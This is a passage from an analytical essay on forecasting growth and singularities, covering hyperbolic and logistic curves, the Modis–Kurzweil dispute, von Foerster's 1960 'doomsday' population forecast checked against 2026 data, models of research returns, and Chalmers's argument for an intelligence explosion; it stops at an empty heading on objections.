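Here e is a positive constant (not the base of natural logarithms). The growth rate is now aN^e, so it goes up as N goes up. To find N, we put everything involving N on one side, which gives N^−(1+e) dN = a dt, and integrate from the start to time t:

(N₀^−e − N^−e) / e = at, so N = (N₀^−e − aet)^(−1/e)

The quantity in the last bracket starts at N₀^−e and falls steadily. As it approaches zero, N grows past every limit. It reaches zero when aet = N₀^−e, which gives the date of infinity, counted from the start:

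T = 1/(a e N₀^e)

Since aN₀^e is the growth rate at the start, T is 1 divided by the product of e and that rate. If a quantity starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and e is 1, it becomes infinite in 50 years.

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by 2 per cent a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic one has e = 1.

| Years from start | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
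|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | no value after year 50 |
| 200 | 9.04 | 54.60 | no value after year 50 |

The date T depends heavily on e, which forecasters have to estimate from data. If growth starts at 2 per cent, T is 50 years away when e is 1, 100 years away when e is 0.5 and 500 years away when e is 0.1. As e approaches zero, the curve approaches an exponential and T moves infinitely far into the future. A 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026 came from a curve with e above zero.

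Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity in this sense, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He repeats an argument for expecting one, which he traces to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers take over the research. After two years they are twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, which is the case e = 1 in the equation above. Hutter adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent a strict mathematical singularity, though computers are so far from the physical limits that growth could still transform the world before it stopped. Growth must therefore depart from the equation before the date T.

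A few data points may not show which kind of growth a forecaster is describing. Bess takes literally Kurzweil's suggestion that progress will double in fourteen years and then again in seven, "and so on". If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years, so progress counted from 2000 becomes infinite in 2028. But under Kurzweil's stated rule, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the first twenty years' worth of progress (at the rate of 2000) takes about 12.5 years, the next twenty takes 6.6, the next 4.5 and the next 3.4. The first two intervals are close to fourteen and seven, but the intervals shrink more and more slowly and their sum grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite at a finite date.

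### Telling a logistic curve from an exponential

Most real growth eventually meets a limit, so a forecaster who sees exponential growth needs to know whether it is the early part of a logistic curve. The equations show how hard this is to tell.

Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve follows the exponential E = K exp(a(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic formula by this exponential gives

N/E = 1/(1 + exp(a(t − t₀))) = 1 − N/K

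The logistic curve therefore falls below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1 per cent of the exponential at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 10 per cent at 10 per cent, and 50 per cent at the midpoint. Modis gives the gap at 10 per cent of the ceiling as 11.1 per cent because he divides it by the lower curve. He thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent, which by his calculation occurs at 13 per cent of the ceiling.

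Telling an exponential from a logistic curve takes longer with real data. If the measurements scatter by 20 per cent either way, they hide a gap of 10 per cent between the curves. A forecaster who fits an exponential also does not know the true early growth rate, so the fitted rate is slightly lower, which makes the gap smaller. Modis found that an exponential fitted the total amount of oil produced in the United States from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did, although the total had reached about 20 per cent of its ceiling by 1951.

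The gap between an exponential curve and one with a ceiling becomes clear only shortly before growth slows. A quantity that doubles every two years in its early phase takes about seven years to go from 1 to 10 per cent of its ceiling, and looks exponential throughout. Little more than six years later it reaches half its ceiling, and growth begins to slow in absolute terms.

Early data are even less useful for estimating the ceiling, because logistic curves with very different ceilings are nearly identical while N is small. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the world's population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. The one he fitted to population from 1900 to 2009 was already flattening out.

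### The dispute between Modis and Kurzweil

Modis concluded that "there are no exponentials", only S-curves whose upper part has not appeared yet. To estimate how much growth might remain, he asked where people would place the knee in three familiar cases: American oil, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population. The knee fell between 7 and 13 per cent of the eventual ceiling. If technology in general is now at its knee, as Kurzweil thinks, it can grow at most about fourteenfold before it levels off, which Modis considered far too little for a singularity.

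This estimate assumes much of what it is meant to show, because it requires a known ceiling. For transistors, Modis set the ceiling himself by making the fitted curve level off by the late 2020s. A process with a ceiling a million times higher would look the same today.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says his book had already described how each technology follows an S-curve and gives way to another. He argues that the measure that matters is calculations per second per dollar, which can be tracked across successive technologies and had shown no sign of slowing. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next, and he calculated that physics allows a further improvement of trillions of times.

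He also accused Modis of choosing irrelevant measures, because gross domestic product, car accidents, AIDS cases, population and nuclear power are not information technologies. He argued that the number of internet users is not a basic measure of communication either, since "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate". A better measure would be the number of bits people send, or bits per dollar.

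Kurzweil has the stronger argument about internet users, whose number can never exceed the number of people. But in his 2005 book he wrote that acceleration applies to measures "ranging from the amount of human knowledge to the size of the economy", and he charted American gross domestic product as an exponential. Since he used the economy as evidence, he can't call it irrelevant when someone fits an S-curve to it.

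Modis had anticipated the point about successive S-curves, arguing that a series of small S-curves can itself trace out a large one, so the succession of technologies may slow down too. His examples were the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three phases. Kurzweil dismissed this as irrelevant, but it is relevant because four successful replacements do not guarantee a fifth. However, Modis did not show that computing had begun to slow on Kurzweil's measure. Even if the large S-curve exists, its ceiling may lie far above anything a singularity would need.

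In a comment printed with the exchange, Vinge asked what level of computing and software is enough to create superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. The S-curve prevents a singularity in his sense only if its ceiling is below that level, and in that case exponential growth up to now makes no difference.

Modis's own forecasts show how easily a pause in growth can be mistaken for a ceiling. He announced the end of the "Internet rush" in 2005, and in 2012 he wrote that the share of Americans using the internet had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent. He thought the European Union would not go much above 67 per cent, and that the rest of the world would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. More than 90 per cent of Americans now use the internet, as do about two-thirds of people worldwide. Modis had allowed for later growth in the poorer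 countries, where he expected a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth, and Kurzweil gives the same reply to the objection that growth in computing will level off.

### Counting AI systems and papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI. They proposed that AI advances in waves, each following a logistic curve, and that its whole history is the sum of these waves. They then fitted the waves' ceilings, midpoints and speeds to the data.

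Jin and colleagues mainly use the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, with 60 yearly points. The best fit has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The first adds about 15 systems, the second adds about 63, and the third will eventually add about 1,665. They conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore think a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

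They compared their model with four others, using several scores. One was the Akaike information criterion, which is lower (better) when a model fits closely and higher when it has more adjustable numbers. The three-wave model scored 168.55, a single logistic curve 371 and an exponential 444. This is good evidence against a single steady exponential since 1950, as expected in a field that has twice boomed and stalled.

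But the log-periodic power law, which physicists have used to describe financial bubbles, did almost exactly as well, scoring 168.88. It combines oscillations with growth that accelerates towards a critical date, so it is much closer to a singularity than to a plateau. The 0.33 difference in scores is far too small to choose between the two models. The data for the total, on which the forecast mainly rests, therefore fit a curve that levels off about as well as one that accelerates towards a critical date. The three-wave model had a larger lead in the separate counts, about 5 points for systems from industry (using two waves instead of three) and 70 for those from universities.

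The data also end in 2023, just before the supposed turning point at the third wave's midpoint in 2024, so the forecast of a slowdown rests on the shape of the rising half. Researchers can also always add another wave to the model. A fit to only the first two waves would have predicted that the total would level off near 79 systems, but the three-wave curve exceeds 700 by 2023. Jin and colleagues state that their forecast assumes no breakthrough, but readers mostly want to know whether one will occur.

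Jin and colleagues describe their further tests as cross-validation, a term statisticians normally use for fitting a model to part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. They instead fitted logistic curves to other datasets, including the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and found a similar midpoint, late in 2024. The agreement gives some support to the idea that AI activity was growing fastest around then, but it does not test whether the curve can predict data it was not fitted to.

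Even a perfect forecast of the number of notable AI systems or papers would not show what AI can do. A count of notable systems gives an early chess program the same weight as a large language model, and like a list of milestones, it depends on someone's judgement of what is notable. If the compilers need a few years to recognise which recent systems matter, the latest totals will be too low and growth will seem to slow. Paper counts depend on how many researchers there are and how much they publish. They would fall if companies kept their results secret or put all their effort into a few very large models, though neither would make the models weaker. Measured abilities kept improving quickly through 2026. A peak in the number of new systems or papers describes activity in the field, so a forecaster interested in capability has to measure what the systems can do.

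### Testing a fitted curve

The simplest test is to hold back the most recent data, fit the curve to the rest, and see whether it predicts what was left out. Jin and colleagues could have fitted their model to the years up to 2015 and compared its forecast with the count from 2016 to 2023. They plan to update their model every year, which will be a real test if they keep the old forecasts.

Modis has passed a test of this kind. He fitted an S-curve to deaths from AIDS in the United States up to 1988, when many people expected the disease to go on spreading exponentially, and got a ceiling of 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The share then followed his curve and levelled off around 1995, before better treatment brought it down. His forecast for the internet used the same method and was wrong, which is a good reason to judge each curve by its own predictions and not by a general belief in S-curves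 or exponentials.

A forecaster should also fit rival curves to the same data, measure how far the points lie from each curve, and check whether curves that fit about equally well give different forecasts. A high correlation is not enough to show a good fit. Modis points out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, though neither describes the other well.

Modis fitted two curves to his milestones and got very different forecasts. In one, change grows by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. The other is bell-shaped, like the rate of logistic growth over time. The bell curve fitted a little better, but he called this a weak argument. It put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the constant-factor curve put them in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. Modis calls the constant-factor curve exponential, but it is hyperbolic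 in calendar time because the interval between milestones also shrinks by the same factor.

In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that no such milestones had appeared in the 2000s or 2010s and kept his date of about 2033 for the next one. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and moved the next one to around 2050. By his own count, a milestone had arrived at least eight years before the bell-shaped curve predicted. Someone who dated the AI breakthrough to the 2010s could even count it as evidence for the rival curve. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still expects change to slow soon. Infinite change clearly did not come by 2023, but forecasts of single milestones are hard to score when the forecaster decides afterwards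 what counts as one.

Finally, a forecast needs an error range, and the range's usefulness depends on which errors it includes. Most ranges allow for uncertainty about the numbers in the chosen equation but assume that the equation is right. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the complexity of genomes against the time when each group of organisms appeared and found a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with complexity doubling about every 376 million years. They extended the line back to a single unit of genetic code and concluded that life began 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so they argued that life came here from elsewhere. Other biologists have suggested that evolution was much faster at the beginning, in which case the line bends and life could have started on Earth. The range of 2.5 billion years does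 not cover that possibility. Extending a line forwards to a singularity in 2045 carries the same risk, and a narrow error range around the date does not reduce it.

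## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to almost two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on that date. Because they published their equation and the date has now passed, we can check both how they made the forecast and how it turned out.

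### The equation and its constants

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster, a physicist, and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at feeding itself and staying alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

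(1/N) dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k)

This is hyperbolic growth, with 1/k as the constant e. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date of infinity, which they called "doomsday".

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to just before 1958, and chose the values that brought the curve closest to the points:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
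- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

Since k is almost 1, the formula puts the population in any year at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error, five and a half years either way, is too large to identify a particular day. Von Foerster chose the 13th because it was his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) of Newsweek, "It was a joke" (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

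The paper argues that its approximate date can be trusted. Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the authors wrote, they had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, so they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

The 4 per cent figure makes the step look small because it measures time, but the curve doubles infinitely many times between 1960 and doomsday. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs the curve backwards, for fun, and puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper explains that its assumption about communication would lose its meaning that far back, but it has no similar check on whether the assumption would hold in the future.

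### Comparing the curve with the population

The table gives the curve's value at the start of each year, calculated from the published constants, beside the approximate actual population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The figure for 1990 is a United Nations estimate quoted in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992). The figure for 2026 comes from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

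The forecast did very well for thirty years. Its curve was 7 per cent too low in 1960 and 5 per cent too low in 1990. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 paper in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 paper, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to decline around 1993.

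The growth rate stopped following the equation about a quarter of a century before the total population fell behind it. On a hyperbolic curve the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and with these constants it is 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). But the population grew faster than the curve during the 1960s, which gave it a lead that took decades to disappear, so a comparison of the totals alone in 1987 would still have seemed to support the forecast.

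The rate fell because people chose to have fewer children. Birth rates had been high for most of history, and when medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, death rates dropped first and the population grew very quickly. Then parents in one country after another began to have smaller families, although they could have fed larger ones. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, and many governments worry about too few births. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

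Even without that choice, growth would have had to slow. At the start of 2024, the curve requires the population to grow by 34 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have had to give birth about 1.4 times a year. Someone could have worked out this limit in 1960, but could not have predicted from it that growth would slow as early as it did.

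The error of 5.5 years did not include any of this. If we move doomsday 5.5 years later and keep the other constants the same, the curve still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number. The error holds only if the equation is right, as does the range Sharov and Gordon gave for the origin of life.

The data also fit a wider range of dates than the published error suggests. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants, and finds that a doomsday around 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well by eye. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and needed only to change k, to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

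### What the authors meant

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported within weeks that he was using the equation to draw attention to a warning about accelerating growth. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. According to the paper, this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its value at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, mostly through people's own decisions rather than central control.

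*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that the 1960 paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a complex system that adapts and regulates itself. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of such systems, so he would have expected something to limit population growth. On this reading, the curve's failure confirms what he believed.

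There is better evidence that the forecast was meant as a warning than that it was meant to make this larger point. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with the population for at least three more generations, an induction from the hundred generations in which it had done so. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that his intention is still hard to determine. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. In an earlier draft, people would "choke" to death rather than be "squeezed". He once wrote a withering answer to a letter that *Science* planned to print, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke too.

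According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that Coale ask a physicist to explain the equations.

In April 1962 they published another reply in *Science*, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". According to the subtitle of the 1960 paper, population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years. That conditional claim is a projection, so smaller families did not make it false. But they also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", a forecast that failed.

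Demographers protect themselves in the same way when they call their figures projections, which leaves readers responsible for using them as forecasts. This is fair if the condition behind the figures is prominent and readers can judge how likely it is to hold. The 1960 paper's condition was that people would keep having large families as they became richer and healthier, and the paper gave no probability for it.

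### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds several phases of growth and not a single hyperbola. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, taking nearly three thousand years to multiply by 2.7. From then until about 1700 CE it grew faster than exponentially. His equation for this phase adds a second term to exponential growth:

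dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second term becomes larger and growth becomes hyperbolic. Around 1700 the constants changed and growth became about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

The phases weaken the argument about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and his curve for 1700 to 2000 reaches it in 2030. A forecaster who fitted the first curve in 1690 would have predicted a date eleven centuries after 2030. The 2030 date is close to von Foerster's 2026 because of growth in the last three centuries, not because the forecasts converged steadily over two thousand years.

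Yakovenko plots 1 divided by the population to show the hyperbolic phase and its end. If k is 1, this number falls by the same amount every year, so the points form a straight line that reaches zero on the date of infinity. The rounded populations in the table give a rough version of the plot. With N in billions, 1/N fell from 0.333 in 1960 to 0.189 in 1990, or about 0.0048 a year. At that pace it would reach zero in 2029. But it fell by only 0.0025 a year during the 1990s and by about 0.0018 a year after 2000. Because the decline slows, the points leave the straight line and the plot no longer gives a date of infinity.

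Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak, arguing that hyperbolic growth has to break down once the population changes substantially within a human lifetime. He borrows a formula from quantum physics for two curves that approach each other without crossing. The formula fits the population data from 1700 to 2023 well and gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

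Yakovenko's forecast is also doubtful, although his curve closely fits the same centuries. DeGeurin's figure of around 8.3 billion for October 2026 is already slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, though Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run a little lower than those of the United Nations. The decline he forecasts is much less plausible. The population would have to shrink by 2.4 billion in 32 years. About 60 million people die each year, so at that rate a world with no births would lose only about 1.9 billion in that time. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later, but his curve still has the population falling after the peak as fast as it rose before it, and nothing about births and deaths requires that.

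### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group assumed that a larger population grows faster but said little about how this happens. The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of inventing something useful, such as a better plough, and everyone else can copy it. More people therefore produce more inventions, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people.

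In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the amount of land is fixed and a population N with technology A produces

Y = A N^α

where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is Y/N = A N^(α−1). Kremer assumes, as the economist Thomas Malthus did, that population rises until output per person is just enough to live on. If we call that amount s, then

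A = s N^(1−α)

so technology determines how many people can live. Because every person is equally likely to have an idea, technology improves at a percentage rate of gN, where g is a constant. The equation for A also shows that technology's growth rate is (1 − α) times the population's. Putting these together gives

(1/N) dN/dt = gN / (1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1, and it reaches infinity at a finite date.

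Kremer tested the mechanism in two ways. First, he found that over most of the past million years, the population grew faster when it was larger. Second, he compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If people are the source of ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. As he expected, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. These are only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in their crops and animals. But they are still better evidence for a mechanism than a close fit to one curve, because Kremer derived the order from his theory and then compared it with separate histories.

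The mechanism also explains why the hyperbolic growth ended. Population growth accelerated only while people turned extra output into extra children. In Kremer's fuller model, birth rates fall once people become rich enough, and the equation no longer holds. People kept inventing things after the 1960s, but the inventions mostly raised incomes.

### Output and the broken loop

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied hyperbolic growth to the economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Wars, plagues and lucky discoveries push output off any smooth curve, so Roodman added random shocks to his model and calculated a range of possible futures. In half of these futures, output becomes infinite by 2047.

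Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods and need not settle into steady growth, not as a literal prediction. The date is also less certain than a range of simulated futures can show. Growth in recent decades was slower than his model predicted, and the model counts the shortfall as random. If growth slowed because people stopped having more children as they grew richer, the slowdown is not random and need not reverse. The early data are weak as well. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate it largely from the population and an assumed income near subsistence. For most of history, the output curve is therefore close to the population curve.

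Some writers conclude that the singularity was in effect cancelled around 1960. Until then, the time in which the world economy doubled had been shrinking for thousands of years, and extrapolating the estimates gave a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. On this account, the economy had accelerated because the number of possible inventors was rising ever faster, and the acceleration slowed when population growth did. Machines such as tractors replaced much human labour in the meantime, but they could not invent better machines.

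This account explains the timing, but it assumes that earlier history was one continuous acceleration. Its supporters see the Industrial Revolution as a continuation of the old curve, in which growth became too fast for population to absorb, so incomes rose instead. Yakovenko, however, finds a break in the population data around 1700. If economic history consists of separate phases with different causes, no single trend ever pointed to a date in this century. The slowdown after 1960 would then have ended one phase and would be little evidence about the next.

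The same account also contains an argument for a future singularity. If growth stopped accelerating because wealth no longer produced more inventors, then AI that can do research could make it accelerate again. A company can spend its profits on computers that run more AI researchers, without being limited by births or waiting twenty years for the researchers to grow up.

For this to work, AI would have to replace people as a source of new ideas, not just help them write up the ideas they have. The extra research would also have to raise output enough to fund more research, even as the easier discoveries run out. The long record of population growth cannot show whether either would happen, because every researcher in that period was human.

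## Whether technological progress feeds on itself

If AI systems did the research, better technology could speed up progress by supplying more researchers. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, which slows progress down. Economists compare these two effects with a short equation.

### The research equation

The equation is

dA/dt = c L^m A^p

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort (for example, the number of researchers) and c is a constant.

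The exponent m measures how much the rate of progress depends on research effort. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If m is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent p measures how past discoveries affect later research. They can help by providing better tools or hinder by leaving only the hard problems. If p is 1, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year, as Kremer assumed. If p is 0, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. If p is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks.

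Now suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort grows in step with technology. This could happen if A is the efficiency of AI software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, so

dA/dt is proportional to A^(m + p)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with e equal to m + p − 1. If m + p is greater than 1, progress accelerates and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls.

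Economists often combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to research:

r = m / (1 − p)

r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If p is below 1, m + p exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 1.

If m = 1, the number of AI researchers doubles each time technology doubles. Further progress also gets harder with each doubling, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. If r is 1.2, it takes 1.78 times as much effort, and with twice as many researchers, each doubling takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89 times as long as the last. The infinite sum 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + … is about 9.2, so infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first. If r is 0.8, the same growth takes 2.38 times as much effort, which is more than twice as many researchers can supply, so each doubling takes about 1.19 times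 as long as the one before.

The table gives the total time these doublings take, as a multiple of the time the first one takes.

| Doublings | Growth in A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 7.3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 24.6 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 163.8 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Endless | infinite | never | never | 9.2 |

After five doublings, the cases r = 1 and r = 1.2 are still close, and uneven progress could easily hide the difference. After twenty, they are far apart, but only if r has stayed constant. The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the length of the first doubling. With r at 1.2, growth becomes infinite in about four and a half years if the first doubling takes six months, and in 92 years if it takes ten years.

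### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists can estimate r from the past, when people did the research. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, technology eventually grows r times as fast, so r is technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort.

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, which they call research productivity. Their main example is Moore's law. The industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling every two years.

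Research productivity also fell in the other fields they studied. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a former IBM executive, gives some of the figures on his blog. Research effort on crop yields doubled between 1970 and 2007 while productivity fell to a quarter of its initial level, so yields were growing half as fast in 2007 as in 1970. In pharmaceuticals, effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014 and productivity fell to a fifth of its initial level. Across 15,000 American companies, productivity fell by 9 per cent a year, according to Chicago Booth's *Economy-boosting ideas are increasingly hard to find*. At that rate, a company needs 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier to grow as fast.

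Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves about every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort that often just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

These findings are evidence that p is below 1, but r can still be above 1. If chip density kept to Moore's law, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes r about 5 for chip density. Each doubling of density took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. In the whole economy, income per person doubles every 35 years if it grows by 2 per cent a year, while effort doubles every 13. That makes r roughly 0.4, but the estimate is crude because Americans also use ideas from abroad and income depends on more than research.

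Much of the gap comes from the choice of A, the measure of technology. Chip density has grown by a factor of millions, while American incomes have grown far less. For a feedback loop, A should measure how much research technology can do, because that speeds up the next round of progress. Neither chip density nor national income measures this directly.

Some economists also doubt that the data show ideas running out. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an argument by Aghion and colleagues (2025) that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. Researchers would then have spread out over more products, and each product could show steeply diminishing returns even if the economy as a whole did not. Kurzweil makes a similar argument about computing, where one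 technology takes over from another.

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

The research equation takes AI researchers for granted. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to show how they would come about and why they would go on improving. He turned Good's short remark about ultraintelligent machines into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
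2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, shortages of resources, or a decision not to build such machines. He thought the most likely obstacle was deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation, so his conclusion is much weaker than Vinge's claim of inevitability.

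For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to copy in a computer. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily extend the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expected the same to be true of AI.

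The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers discussed this possibility and considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself.

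Chalmers expected proportionality mainly because of a comparison between people. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seemed to lead to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, so the example gives the thesis little support.

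Chalmers later published a parody of the argument, which a teacher had suggested to him at a talk. If someone trained a "superteacher" better than all existing teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily train teachers who are 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish an explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers agreed that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

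Chalmers showed that the argument applies to any ability, not just a single quantity called intelligence, as long as having more of that ability makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming is one candidate. An explosion in programming ability would matter outside computing only if it also helped with other things, such as science, and how closely such abilities are correlated is an open question.

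### Objections to runaway improvement

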